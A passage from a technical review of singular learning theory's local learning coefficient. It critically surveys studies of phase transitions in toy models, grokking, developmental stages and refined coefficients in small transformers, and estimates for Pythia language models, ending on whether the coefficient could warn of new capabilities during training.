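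Calculating both MacKay's count and the LLC estimate at the same checkpoint, with α = γ/(nβ), would be more informative than calculating either alone. If they agree near a minimum, the LLC estimate adds little information to the Hessian. If the LLC estimate is clearly higher, as it should be at W₁ = W₂ = T, a likely reason is that the loss grows at higher than quadratic order in some directions, though too large a step size can also inflate the estimate. During training, a rise or fall in the LLC estimate is more convincing evidence of a change in degeneracy when a change in MacKay's count, or in the gap between the two numbers, accounts for it. A change in the trace could come from rescaled weights alone.

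## Phase transitions in toy models and in grokking

### How two regions of weights compete

The free energy formula implies that the best region of weights can depend on the amount of data. Let region A contain a solution with a higher loss and a lower LLC, and region B a solution with a lower loss and a higher LLC. Leaving out the terms that stay bounded or grow like log log n, B has the lower free energy when

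n (L_A − L_B) > (λ_B − λ_A) log n

The left side is B's advantage from fitting the data better, which grows in proportion to n. The right side is the penalty for B's extra effective parameters, which grows only as log n. The advantage therefore exceeds the penalty once the dataset is large enough.

Suppose B's loss is 0.01 lower and its λ is 5 higher. The two sides are equal when n / log n = 500, or at about n = 4,170.

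| Training examples | B's advantage from its lower loss | B's penalty for its higher LLC | More probable region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 34.5 | A |
| 4,170 | 41.7 | 41.7 | Neither |
| 10,000 | 100.0 | 46.1 | B |

The posterior's switch from A to B is a Bayesian phase transition, and it happens quickly because free energy is on a logarithmic scale. A is about 77 times as probable as B with 3,670 examples, but B is about 86 times as probable as A with 4,670.

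If the neglected terms add 5 to B's free energy, the crossing moves from 4,170 to about 4,730 examples. The crossing also depends on which training examples are drawn, because the posterior depends on the training loss, while the calculation uses averages. If B's advantage on single examples has a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.1, its total advantage over 4,170 examples has a standard deviation of about 6.5. That can move the crossing by roughly 700 examples in either direction.

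If B has both lower loss and lower LLC, there is normally no crossing, and B is more probable at every n where the formula applies.

### From sample size to training time

A Bayesian phase transition compares posteriors for datasets of different sizes. A dynamical transition happens within one training run on a fixed dataset, when the weights linger near one solution and then move rapidly to another. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, studied both in the same small network and stress that neither has to accompany the other. Anyone who uses the free energy formula to interpret an LLC curve from training nevertheless needs some link between them. The argument for a link has four premises:

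1. With enough data, the posterior concentrates near the solutions with the best combination of loss and LLC. This follows from the free energy formula wherever its conditions hold.
2. The same solutions shape the path of SGD. The gradient vanishes at each of them, so weights that come close slow down and the loss curve flattens into a plateau. This is true of descent on any smooth surface, but a particular run may pass near only a few of the solutions.
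3. The noise in SGD makes it favour degenerate regions roughly as the posterior does. Most of the dispute is about this premise.
4. SGD moves between solutions in the same direction as the posterior does when n grows, from high loss and low LLC to low loss and high LLC.

Chen and colleagues turned the last premise into the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, according to which every dynamical transition in training has a corresponding Bayesian transition between the same two regions. The hypothesis does not imply that SGD makes every Bayesian transition. Since dynamical transitions lower the loss, the clearest counterexample would be a dynamical transition that also lowered the LLC.

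### Polygons in the toy model of superposition

Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, by letting the features overlap. Researchers at Anthropic introduced a toy model of it in 2022. In the version that Chen and colleagues analysed, the network compresses six inputs into two numbers and then tries to reconstruct them:

f(x) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Only one of the six inputs is nonzero at a time, with a value between 0 and 1. W has six columns of two numbers each, which one can draw as six arrows in a plane. With the 12 entries of W and the six biases, the network has 18 parameters.

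The known solutions are regular polygons. In the pentagon, five arrows point in evenly spaced directions and the network does not represent the sixth input. The hexagon represents all six inputs. A variant of the pentagon gives the unrepresented input a positive bias of 1/12, so the network always outputs that input's average value, which lowers the loss a little. The square leaves two inputs unrepresented and has similar variants.

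| Solution | Loss | Exact LLC | Estimated LLC (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square with one positive bias | 0.104 | Unknown | 5.8 (1.5) |
| Pentagon | 0.069 | 7 | 7.7 (0.9) |
| Pentagon with a positive bias | 0.062 | 8.5 | 9.9 (1.3) |
| Hexagon | 0.048 | 8.5 | 9.0 (0.6) |

The exact values come from counting free directions. Rotating all the arrows together changes nothing, so the hexagon fixes 17 of the 18 weights and has λ = 8.5. In the pentagon, the sixth arrow can be any sufficiently short vector, and its bias can be any number negative enough for that arrow. This frees three more weights and lowers λ to 7. The positive bias removes this freedom because the bias must be exactly 1/12 and the sixth arrow must be zero.

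No exact values exist for the squares with six inputs, because the loss is not analytic there and the usual theory does not apply. Even for a simpler version with four inputs, Chen and colleagues obtained values from 4 to 5.5, depending on the direction of approach to the square.

The estimates for the other three solutions are between 6% and 17% too high. To get these estimates, Chen and colleagues chose the step size by hand for each group of solutions with similar losses. They also discarded every chain in which more than 5% of the samples had a lower loss than the starting point. Such tuning is possible for a known solution but not for an arbitrary checkpoint in the middle of training.

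To look for Bayesian transitions, they sampled the posterior at a range of dataset sizes, using ten datasets of each size. They classified each sample by the number of corners of its polygon and the number of positive biases. The hexagon's loss is 0.02055 lower than the pentagon's, and its λ is 1.5 higher. Based on these differences alone, their free energies would cross at about n = 445. But the prior favours small weights, and the hexagon's are larger, which adds 2.75 to its free energy and moves the predicted crossing to 601. In the experiment, the posterior switched from pentagons to hexagons between 600 and 700 examples.

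This is one of the few quantitative tests of the free energy formula at small n, but the paper inconsistently uses half the squared error in the likelihood and the full squared error in the loss values. Including the factor of one half in the loss values would move the predicted crossing to about 1,300, so the agreement holds only if the sampler also used the full squared error.

Chen and colleagues then trained the network with SGD on 1,000 examples, starting close to a square. Fewer than ten of the 30 runs made a transition, and in all of those the estimated LLC rose whenever the loss dropped, for example when the network moved from a square to the pentagon. Another 400 runs, started from posterior samples for n = 100, also spent most of their time on plateaus at the losses of known solutions. Plateaus with lower loss had higher LLC estimates.

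Part of this pattern could come from the estimator, because a chain that starts at a high loss can more easily escape to lower losses. Indeed, the estimates for the most degenerate squares were negative. This problem does not affect the exact values for the move from the pentagon to its variant with a positive bias, which SGD also made. Those values rise from 7 to 8.5 while the loss falls.

However, SGD never moved from the pentagon to the hexagon, even though the hexagon is about 1,700 times as probable according to the formula with 1,000 examples. Chen and colleagues suggest that the move may be very unlikely at any one step. The result is compatible with the antecedent hypothesis, but it shows that a large difference in free energy does not guarantee a transition within a realistic training time.

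They also checked the hypothesis for each transition that SGD made. Free energy curves suggested a matching Bayesian transition in all but two cases. In those two, the curves are predicted to cross at so few examples that small errors in the LLC or in the constant terms could remove the crossing.

### Whether SGD behaves like a Bayesian sampler

The missing hexagon illustrates a general objection to the argument. The posterior assigns probability to all regions at once, but SGD follows one path from one starting point. SGD's noise also depends on the data and is stronger in some directions than in others. A barrier of high loss can keep SGD out of a better region for longer than any practical training run.

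In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) mention two earlier replies. Stephan Mandt and colleagues showed in 2016 that SGD can approximately sample from the posterior near a minimum, but their theory requires the loss to be quadratic there. In 2020 Chris Mingard and colleagues found experimentally that the solutions SGD reaches are related to those of Bayesian sampling. They did not explain the relationship for degenerate minima.

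Hennick and De Baerdemacker try to supply that explanation by treating SGD as diffusion through a porous material. Weights with a low loss correspond to the pores, and the LLC describes how the pore volume scales. In ordinary diffusion, the distance from the starting point grows like the square root of time. In their model it grows as

R(t) ∝ t^(d_s / 2λ)

where the spectral dimension d_s measures how fast SGD spreads through the region it can reach. Their main result concerns a region in which λ is constant and SGD has settled into a steady state. With the friction constant set to 1, the probability of finding SGD at the weights w is then

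p(w) ∝ exp(−L(w)/D), with D = ξ^(2 − 2λ/d_s)

Here L is the training loss, and ξ is the length scale over which one averages the loss surface. For n training examples, raising this distribution to the power nD gives exp(−nL(w)), the likelihood in the Bayesian posterior. SGD therefore samples a tempered posterior, whose temperature depends on how easily the weights can move in that region.

They tested this on small networks that learn to separate two interlocking crescents of points. They trained many copies with SGD, grouped the solutions into clusters, and compared the share of solutions in each cluster with the share under SGLD. SGD concentrated more on one cluster than SGLD did. After the temperature correction, the two distributions nearly coincided, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.009 (zero means identical).

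This number makes the test look stronger than it is. Hennick and De Baerdemacker chose ξ by comparing how well different values fitted the SGD results. SGLD also moves by small gradient steps, so it can have the same trouble as SGD reaching distant regions. Agreement between the two methods therefore doesn't show that either matches the full posterior.

Their experiments on larger networks support slow diffusion more than the role of the LLC. The power law fitted the movement of the weights very well, but they obtained d_s from the same fit, so any exponent would have been acceptable. They also report a strong correlation between the average LLC and the total distance travelled in networks trained on MNIST, which is more direct evidence of the LLC's role.

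Such networks also probably do not reach a steady state. For ResNet18 the fitted exponent was 0.004, so training a thousand times as long would move the weights only about 3% further. For the three small language models, the exponents were between 0.32 and 0.49. The theory also assumes large batches and does not cover adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which most language models are trained with.

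If the theory is right, it supports the third premise within a region that SGD has already reached. It does not predict when SGD will move from one region to another, because the derivation requires λ to be constant and λ changes during a transition. The antecedent hypothesis remains a conjecture supported by a toy model.

### Grokking

In grokking, a network first fits its training examples perfectly while doing badly on new ones, and learns to generalise only much later. The standard example is addition modulo a prime p, where the network receives two numbers and outputs the remainder of their sum after division by p. For p = 53 there are 2,809 possible input pairs. Researchers often train on 40% of them, about 1,124, and test on the rest.

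The network can fit the training sums either by storing each answer or by implementing a rule that works for all of them. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) speculates that the complexity of memorisation grows with the training set, while that of the rule stays constant. A table of 1,124 answers takes about 6,400 bits, and doubling the number of answers doubles its size, so with enough data the rule is simpler than the table. The paper also describes a late cleanup phase in which training removes the weights used for memorisation.

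Grokking poses a problem for the antecedent hypothesis. The rule has a much lower loss than memorisation when measured over all possible sums. If the rule also has the lower LLC, the two free energies never cross, and there is no Bayesian transition to match the one in training. A crossing could still exist if the memorising solution's LLC grows with the dataset, but the calculation above doesn't cover that case because it uses a fixed λ for each region.

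Cullen and colleagues avoid the problem by keeping the dataset fixed and using only the training loss. Both solutions then have a loss near zero, so the posterior favours the one with the lower LLC. Why SGD finds that solution only after a delay is a separate question about optimisation.

Several results confirm that the delay depends on more than the LLC. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, trained networks with two hidden layers in 384 configurations and fitted a power law to the time before generalisation:

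time ∝ width^(−0.27) · data^(−2.04) · (learning rate)^(−0.50) · (weight decay)^(−0.64)

Doubling the data shortens the delay by a factor of about 4. Doubling the learning rate shortens it by a factor of 1.4, even though the learning rate does not appear in the free energy. Weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero, also affects the timing, although it acts like a smooth prior and so leaves the LLC of a given solution unchanged.

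### Whether memorising solutions have a higher LLC

In 2023, the first LLC experiments on modular addition compared networks that had learned the rule with networks that could only memorise. To rule out generalisation, the experimenters replaced addition with a random commutative operation, whose answers followed no rule except that the order of the inputs didn't matter. The estimated LLC grew linearly with the modulus p for the networks that generalised and roughly with p² for those that memorised, as one would expect if each memorised entry in the p × p table adds to the LLC. The quadratic pattern was less clear above p = 25, where it was harder to train the networks to fit the random answers.

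The closed formulas that Cullen and colleagues derived for networks with squaring units do not establish the same order. For p = 53 and 1,024 hidden units, the formulas give an LLC between about 2,800 and 27,100 for a memorising solution and 80,896 for a generic solution that generalises. These figures are not directly comparable, because the memorisation formula leaves out the first-layer weights.

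Dead or duplicate units would lower the LLC of the generalising solution, but it would fall below the whole range for memorisation only if the network used at most 35 of its 1,024 units. Cullen and colleagues' experiments make this unlikely, since the final estimates rose in proportion to the number of hidden units. Cullen and colleagues conclude that a wide network does not simply contain a smaller solution plus redundant units. But in the 2023 experiments, larger networks had only slightly higher estimates. The two sets of experiments used different architectures and sampler settings, and it is unclear which difference explains the conflict.

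In a side experiment on fitting sine waves, Lakkapragada (2025), *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, found that a wide ReLU network that memorised the data had a lower estimated LLC than a small model built from sines and cosines. Lakkapragada attributes this to the wide network's many degeneracies. A high LLC alone is therefore not enough to identify memorisation, though the result does not contradict those on modular addition, because it compares two different architectures.

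### How closely the LLC follows test accuracy

Cullen and colleagues ran the largest study of the LLC during grokking. They trained the network with 1,024 squaring units on addition modulo 53 from 100 random starting points, for up to 100,000 passes through the data. They estimated the LLC using only the training examples.

The training loss fell sharply early on, and training accuracy quickly reached its maximum. The average LLC rose to a peak and then declined while validation accuracy, measured on sums outside the training set, increased sharply. The curves were similar for other values of p, widths, learning rates and amounts of weight decay. The LLC therefore reflected a change that neither the training loss nor the training accuracy showed.

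The study compares the LLC and accuracy curves by eye and gives no correlation or time lag, so it does not show how precisely the LLC marks the onset of generalisation. Averaging 100 runs can also hide differences in timing between runs.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found a looser match in a single run, also with p = 53. They compared the LLC with an effective number of features, estimated by training an auxiliary network to decompose the hidden activations. The number of features dropped sharply when the network generalised, around epoch 60. The LLC rose early in training and then declined smoothly, with no comparable drop. The two measures had a correlation of 0.91, but any two curves that mostly decline during training will correlate.

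The Hessian trace helps to interpret the LLC estimates in the larger study. Up to the end of grokking, the trace and the LLC rose and fell together. At these sampler settings, a direction with curvature well below 0.4 adds little to the estimate, so a general flattening of the loss could explain the fall in both curves without any direction becoming exactly flat. After both accuracies had levelled off, the LLC kept falling while the trace began to rise, which a general flattening cannot explain. In the quadratic approximation, some directions must have become flatter while others became sharper, which agrees with Cullen and colleagues' view that the network was simplifying its solution further. This evidence is stronger than the earlier joint fall, but it comes from the period after generalisation.

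The slope of the loss probably causes only small errors in this study. The sampler used nβ = 30, so a gradient of size 0.1 would lower the estimate by at most about 2, far less than in experiments where nβ is in the thousands.

A measure that involves no sampling also rises and falls during grokking. In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) simplified each network's weights as much as they could while keeping the change in loss within a fixed tolerance, then used the compressed file size as a measure of complexity. Complexity rose during memorisation and fell when the network generalised, and this pattern held for several tolerances. Networks trained without regularisation never generalised, and their complexity stayed high. The rise and fall in file size makes it less likely that the peak in the LLC is an artefact of SGLD, although file size and the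 LLC measure different things.

### Free energy and the time to generalise

Lakkapragada proposed that the time between memorisation and generalisation in grokking grows exponentially with the drop in free energy. The idea came from the Arrhenius equation in chemistry, which relates the speed of a reaction to an energy barrier.

Of 500 networks trained on addition modulo 53, 168 grokked. Among these, larger drops tended to go with longer delays, but the relationship explained little of the variation. Its direction is also hard to interpret because the paper defines the change in free energy with one sign but describes it with the opposite sign.

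There are two more basic problems. The Arrhenius equation depends on the height of the barrier between two states, but the experiment measured only the difference between their free energies, which doesn't determine the barrier's height. Lakkapragada lists estimating the barrier as future work. The calculated free energy is also very sensitive to errors in the LLC. With about 1,124 examples, log n is about 7, so an error of 10 in one LLC estimate changes the calculated drop by about 70.

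A second experiment used 60 toy models of superposition. The trend had the opposite sign, and it reversed again when Lakkapragada used a simpler method to detect the transitions in the loss curve. Lakkapragada calls this result inconclusive.

### Why the LLC can rise or fall in a transition

The LLC can rise in the toy model and fall during grokking because the free energy has two terms, nL and λ log n. A network can reduce its free energy by lowering either term, as long as any rise in the other is smaller.

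The toy model could lower its loss only by representing more of the data. Replacing the pentagon with the hexagon constrains three more weights, which raises λ by 1.5 and the penalty by 1.5 log n. The better fit outweighs this penalty once the dataset is large enough. Early in grokking, the LLC also rises as the training loss falls, because each answer the network memorises further constrains its weights.

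Once the network has memorised every training example, almost no training loss is left to remove, so the free energy can fall substantially only if λ falls. A rule that gives the same answers with fewer constraints on the weights has a lower λ. For a dataset of 1,124 examples, reducing λ by 100 lowers the free energy by about 700, even if the training loss does not change.

However, learning a new rule should raise the LLC if the network has not already memorised the relevant answers, because the rule then adds constraints. The direction of the change therefore depends on what the rule replaces, and we cannot tell from the direction alone whether the network has started to generalise.

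Both changes can also happen at once in a network that learns many things. If a language model learns a new rule for one kind of text while discarding memorised answers for another, the LLC of the whole network may stay nearly the same. Refined LLCs, which cover only some of the weights or one kind of data, could separate the two changes.

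## Stages in the training of transformers

### Dividing training at plateaus in the LLC

In the toy model of superposition, researchers know the main solutions in advance and can tell which one the weights are near. Nobody knows the main solutions for a transformer, so Hoogland and colleagues used the LLC curve alone to divide training into stages, then looked for changes in the network that matched those stages.

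They studied two transformers. One is a language model with about 3 million weights that predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its two layers each have eight attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The other is the regression transformer from the Hessian comparison, which infers a linear rule from examples.

A stage boundary is a plateau, a checkpoint where the LLC briefly stops changing. The idea comes from the pauses between Bayesian phase transitions. To find plateaus, Hoogland and colleagues smoothed the LLC curve, calculated its slope with respect to the logarithm of the training step, and looked for points where the slope was zero. If the curve levelled off without turning, the slope might never reach exactly zero, so they accepted the flattest point nearby if its slope was below a chosen threshold.

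This rule gave five stages for each network.

| Stage | Training steps | Main change found |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | Predicts each token from the one before it |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | Learns common short sequences and starts to use token positions |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Heads that attend to the previous token develop |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Heads that continue repeated patterns develop |
| LM5 | After 17,000 | None |
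| LR1 | 0–1,000 | Learns the best prediction that ignores the examples |
| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | Learns to use the examples |
| LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | Gets worse on unusually large inputs, and many normalisation weights shrink to zero |
| LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | The same changes continue, and the shrinkage spreads to earlier layers |
| LR5 | After 320,000 | None |

### How the stages were checked

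For LM1, Hoogland and colleagues compared the language model's predictions with the frequencies of token pairs in the training data. The match was closest around step 900, when the cross-entropy was 0.3 above the lowest possible value. Setting the weights that encode token positions to zero barely affected the loss before step 900, but affected it increasingly afterwards. During LM2, the model improved more at completing 1,000 common sequences of three or four tokens than it did in general at the same positions.

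The changes in LM3 and LM4 form an induction circuit, which lets a model continue a pattern it has seen earlier in the same text. A previous-token head in the first layer gives each token information about the token before it. An induction head in the second layer then finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts whatever followed it. For example, the model splits the name "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley". After reading the name once, the model can complete it the next time "D" appears.

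Hoogland and colleagues measured how much attention each head paid to the relevant tokens in random sequences. Two first-layer heads attended increasingly to the previous token during LM3 and LM4, and two second-layer heads attended increasingly to the earlier match during LM4. The model's loss late in a text also fell relative to its loss early in the text, as expected if it was learning from context. However, the second-layer heads had already begun to use the first-layer heads' outputs in LM2, so the stage boundaries do not mark when the circuit began to form.

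In the regression transformer, the rules average to zero, so the best prediction without using the examples is zero. The network's average squared prediction reached its minimum slightly after the end of LR1. In LR2 the network learned to use the examples. During LR3 and LR4 it kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones.

Many weights in the final normalisation layer also went to zero in these two stages, although the training loss did not penalise large weights. If one of these weights is zero, some weights in the next layer no longer affect the output, which could explain why the LLC fell. But the argument strictly requires exact zeros, and Hoogland and colleagues do not know how much of the fall it explains.

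A fall in both the loss and the LLC would contradict the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. The toy model produced no counterexample. Stages LR3 and LR4 may be counterexamples, although the LLC values are only estimates and the smaller terms in the formula could change the comparison. Hoogland and colleagues call the theory of these stages an open problem.

### How much freedom there is in choosing boundaries

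The boundaries between stages depend on the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, the threshold for a plateau and the choice between ordinary and logarithmic time. The procedure is automatic once these are fixed.

The slope in logarithmic time is the ordinary slope multiplied by the step number. An LLC that rises by 1 every 1,000 steps has a logarithmic slope of 1 at step 1,000 and 100 at step 100,000. With a fixed slope threshold, much of late training would therefore look like a plateau in ordinary time.

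The smoothed curve turns from rising to falling at the same points on both scales. The boundary between LR2 and LR3 is such a point, so it is fairly robust. The boundary between LR3 and LR4 depends on the threshold, because the LLC falls on both sides of it. It is also the least convincing boundary, because similar changes occur before and after it and the loss curve does not clearly show it.

Hoogland and colleagues trained each network from five random seeds, and the results support the overall shape of the curves. All five regression runs had the same five stages, with little variation. All five language runs had LM1 to LM4, but LM5 split into further stages in three of them. Hoogland and colleagues drew no conclusions from these extra stages because late estimates for the language model were noisy.

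LLC boundaries with the same number can mark different changes in different models. Like the two-layer model, a one-layer language model started to use token positions and came closest to the token-pair frequencies at step 900. But this was its second LLC boundary, because its estimated LLC had already peaked and then dropped between steps 400 and 900. Hoogland and colleagues did not investigate the drop.

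Only the first two stage boundaries are clear in the regression transformer's loss curve, and none are as clear in the language model's. The LLC therefore adds the most information for the language model and for the late part of the regression transformer's training.

The main weakness is that Hoogland and colleagues searched for matching changes after finding the boundaries, so some matches would occur by chance. If an event were equally likely at any point in logarithmic time between steps 100 and 50,000, it would have about a 13% chance of falling within 10% of one of the four language model boundaries. One match is weak evidence, and a search through many measurements would probably find several by chance. Gradual changes are even weaker evidence because they overlap with a stage wherever its boundaries lie. A stricter test would be to choose the measurements and the plateau rule in advance,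 apply them to new networks, and compare the results with randomly placed boundaries.

### Refined LLCs

An LLC for the whole network cannot show which part has changed. Wang and colleagues introduced refined LLCs to find out. Split the trained weights w* into the weights of interest, v*, and all the others, u*. Choose a data distribution and let L′ be the population loss on it. Then keep u* fixed and measure the volume

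V(ε) = volume of { v near v* : |L′(u*, v) − L′(u*, v*)| < ε }

The refined LLC is the exponent that determines how fast this volume shrinks as ε approaches zero. A weight-refined LLC uses the original training distribution but only some of the weights, such as those of one attention head. A data-refined LLC uses different data, such as computer code. The two refinements can be combined. To estimate a refined LLC, the sampler moves only the chosen weights and computes the loss on the chosen data.

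Refined LLCs do not add up to the LLC of the whole network. In the slope model with a true slope of 6, each weight has a refined LLC of 1/2 at the point (2, 3), because changing either one alone changes the slope. But the whole model also has an LLC of 1/2, since the two changes can cancel. If the true slope is zero, each weight has a refined LLC of 0 at the crossing point, while the whole model still has an LLC of 1/2. A head therefore cannot be said to hold a certain percentage of the network's effective parameters.

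Changing the data can also bias the estimate, because weights that minimise the loss on general text may still leave it with a slope on code. Wang and colleagues therefore rely more on the order of the estimates and the shape of their curves than on the values.

### Grouping attention heads by their curves

Wang and colleagues estimated the refined LLC of all 16 heads throughout the training of a two-layer language model with the same architecture. To classify the heads independently of the LLC, they replaced each head's output in turn with its average value and examined the 1,000 predictions that worsened most. They identified two previous-token heads, one head that attends to the current token, and two induction heads. The other 11 mainly help to predict multigrams, which are common token sequences that may have gaps, such as an opening bracket and its matching closing bracket.

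An automatic method then grouped the LLC curves by their size and shape, and the groups matched the types of head in both layers. This match is unlikely to be luck. If the eight second-layer heads were split at random into groups of two and six, the chance that the two induction heads would form the smaller group is 1 in 28. For the first layer, with groups of five, two and one, the chance of a correct split is 1 in 168. These odds take the group sizes as given, so they somewhat overstate how unlikely the match is.

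Second-layer heads with a higher LLC had memorised more multigrams. All the heads have the same number of weights, so size cannot explain the differences in LLC. These differences fit the idea that memorising many sequences constrains more weights than learning a simple rule for continuing a pattern.

### Induction heads that specialise in code

At the end of training, the two induction heads had almost the same refined LLC on general text, but one had a clearly higher value on code. Wang and colleagues predicted that this head had specialised in patterns that are common in code, and tested this by disabling each head in turn. Disabling the head with the higher value most impaired the model's handling of repeated patterns with punctuation and special characters. The examples most affected by disabling the other head looked less like code.

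The LLC on code also peaked several thousand steps later for the head that specialised in code, which suggested that the two heads had developed at different times. To test this, Wang and colleagues disabled one head at a time and measured when the rest of the network became better at learning from context. When the code head was left active, the improvement came around that head's LLC peak, and the same was true of the other head. This is more convincing than a match between stages of the whole network, because the LLC led to a specific prediction about each head and a different method confirmed it.

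### The multigram circuit

Wang and colleagues also used refined LLCs to find a previously undescribed circuit. They computed a refined LLC on text generated by a one-layer transformer. A one-layer transformer can predict simple multigrams but cannot combine heads from two layers, so this LLC should mostly reflect what a head has learned about simple multigrams.

Early in training, the curves for this data resembled those for ordinary text. They began to separate around LM3. The LLC on the simple data fell strongly for the first-layer multigram heads, although disabling these heads still mainly harmed multigram predictions. Wang and colleagues suspected that the heads had forgotten some simple multigrams and begun to help the second layer with more complex ones. They checked this in three ways:

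- They disabled a first-layer multigram head at different times. At step 8,500 this harmed one set of multigrams. At the end of training it mostly harmed closing brackets, which were also the speciality of a second-layer head.
- They altered only the signals that the first-layer multigram heads sent to that second-layer head, a technique called path patching. This raised the loss on nested brackets from about the time they had predicted. For brackets that were not nested, the effect was small by the end of training.
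- They measured how strongly second-layer heads read from the outputs of first-layer heads. These connections strengthened together among the multigram heads during LM4.

The path patching result is the strongest evidence that the two layers work together. The LLC was used only as a guide to where and when to look, and one success does not show how often such guidance is right.

*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) analyzes single tokens instead of whole datasets. For a model with 3 million weights, it computes 16 susceptibilities for each token in its context, one per attention head. These are covariances over randomly perturbed weights, so they show which heads are involved with which kinds of token, but they do not measure the effective parameter count.

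### Structure that forms and later fades

A network can also learn a general method and later abandon it. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues studied this in regression transformers with 2.65 million weights (*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, 2025). Each training sequence had 16 noisy examples of a linear rule with eight coefficients. The rules came from a fixed set, whose size ranged from 1 to 32,768 across experiments, except in one experiment with an unlimited supply of rules.

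The network could approximate either of two methods. The first memorises the M rules and averages them, giving each rule t_m the weight

exp( −(sum of squared errors of t_m on the examples so far) / 2σ² )

where σ² is the variance of the noise. The second is ridge regression, which estimates the rule directly from the examples:

t̂ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ XᵀY

Here X contains the inputs of the examples and Y contains their outputs. Ridge regression also works on new rules, but memorisation has the lower loss on the training distribution for every finite M.

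When M was very small, the networks went straight to memorisation. For M between 16 and 128, the loss on new rules first fell towards that of ridge regression and then rose again as the networks specialised. For M of 362 or more, the networks learned ridge regression and kept it. Panwar and colleagues had already seen the temporary improvement in 2024, so the LLC was not needed to discover it.

Carroll and colleagues used the LLC to explain the shift from ridge regression to memorisation. They argue that a small set of rules is easy to memorise, so memorisation has a lower loss and a lower LLC than ridge regression. With a larger set, memorisation takes more effective parameters and has a smaller advantage in loss. Training should then favour ridge regression at first and memorisation later.

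The timing of the switch depends strongly on the loss gap. Suppose memorisation has an LLC that is 20 higher. The two free energies then cross at about 20,000 examples if its loss is 0.01 lower, but at about 250,000 if its loss is only 0.001 lower. A large enough M could therefore delay the switch beyond the end of training.

The measurements broadly agree with this explanation. The loss gap shrank as M grew. The estimated LLC of the memorising networks rose with M and passed that of the ridge networks near the values of M where the temporary ridge solution first appeared. But the LLC of the memorising networks stopped rising above M = 32, which Carroll and colleagues had not expected. They suggest that these networks may not have fully learned the memorising method.

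The comparison also takes its LLC for ridge regression from networks trained on very many rules. The LLC depends on the data as well as the weights, so ridge regression could have a different LLC on data from 64 rules. A more direct test would estimate the LLC within one run, at the checkpoint closest to ridge regression and again at the end.

The free energy formula also implies that networks should eventually switch from ridge regression to memorisation for every finite M, but those with the largest M never did. Carroll and colleagues could not determine whether the cause was too little training, limited capacity or a real difference between gradient training and Bayesian inference.

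These networks learn the general method first and memorise later, the reverse of the order in grokking. A rising LLC may therefore mean that a network is about to stop generalising.

### Language models with billions of weights

Pythia-6.9B, with 6.9 billion weights, is the largest language model whose LLC researchers have tracked through training. Urdshals and colleagues estimated the LLC of Pythia models of many sizes at checkpoints between steps 2,000 and 90,000. They left out later checkpoints because the original training runs appeared to be unstable. One estimate for the largest model took about 3.5 hours on an H200, a high-end graphics processor. At that rate, estimating the LLC at all 154 published checkpoints would take about 540 hours.

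The LLC rose smoothly with training in every model except the three smallest, which had between 14 and 70 million weights. There were no obvious plateaus that would divide training into stages like those of the small language model. Urdshals and colleagues point out that compressibility looks much the same plotted against the LLC as against the training step, which supports the earlier doubt about drawing strong conclusions from the correlation between compressibility and the LLC.

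Smooth curves do not rule out stages in the development of large models. The first checkpoint came after 2,000 steps, so the study could have missed early changes. The sampler was also coarse, since in the quadratic approximation a direction needed a curvature of about 10 to count for half its full value. Many small changes at different times could also average out. Hoogland and colleagues expected only large changes, such as the start of in-context learning, to appear in the LLC of a whole network. Chen and Murfet found that estimates are insensitive to weak patterns in the data, so a skill needed for few tokens may barely affect the LLC.

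In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) instead examined each of the 144 attention heads and feed-forward blocks of Pythia-1B separately, at all 154 checkpoints. They also mention that other researchers have applied the LLC or related susceptibility methods to a reward model, which scores the outputs of another model, with 9 billion weights.

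The task was to predict the correct closing bracket in nested sequences. Pythia-1B learned this only partly, with a final accuracy of 59.5% for four types of bracket. They first identified a circuit for the task without using the LLC, by intervening on the model's components. This gave them an independent account of what the components do, which earlier work on large models had lacked.

They found a serious problem with ordinary SGLD estimates at this scale. With the usual pull towards the trained weights, the sampler moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions. When the pull was strong enough to prevent this, the estimate reflected only the prior and contained almost no information about the data. If the sampler moved similarly far with the settings that Urdshals and colleagues used, their curves describe a much wider region than the neighbourhood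 in which the LLC is defined.

Ji and colleagues therefore kept their samples within a region where the predictions stayed nearly the same. They measured the loss as the difference from the checkpoint's own predictions, which makes every checkpoint an exact minimum. They also calculated the Fisher information of each component, which gives the quadratic part of the LLC estimate.

Changes in a component's Fisher trace correlated with changes in how much the model's predictions depended on that component, with a median partial rank correlation of 0.51 between neighbouring checkpoints. However, this correlation largely reflected a trend shared by all components, so it gives little information about where a particular ability was forming. A count of the constrained directions, which is closer to an effective parameter count, was more specific to each component. It generally followed changes in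 importance across components, but not the continued growth of a circuit component that had already formed.

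## Whether the coefficient can warn of new capabilities

Researchers have mostly computed LLC curves for transformers from saved checkpoints after training had ended, when they could already check what the network had learned. Someone monitoring a live run has only the checkpoints so far and wants to know whether the network will soon gain a new capability.

### What a training monitor needs

Detecting a change after training, tracking it as it happens and predicting it are different tasks. Hoogland and colleagues detected stage boundaries after the fact, because nobody can recognise a plateau until the curve has left it. In Cullen and colleagues' grokking experiments, the LLC fell while accuracy on new sums rose, which is closer to tracking. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, nobody has yet used the LLC to predict a transition.

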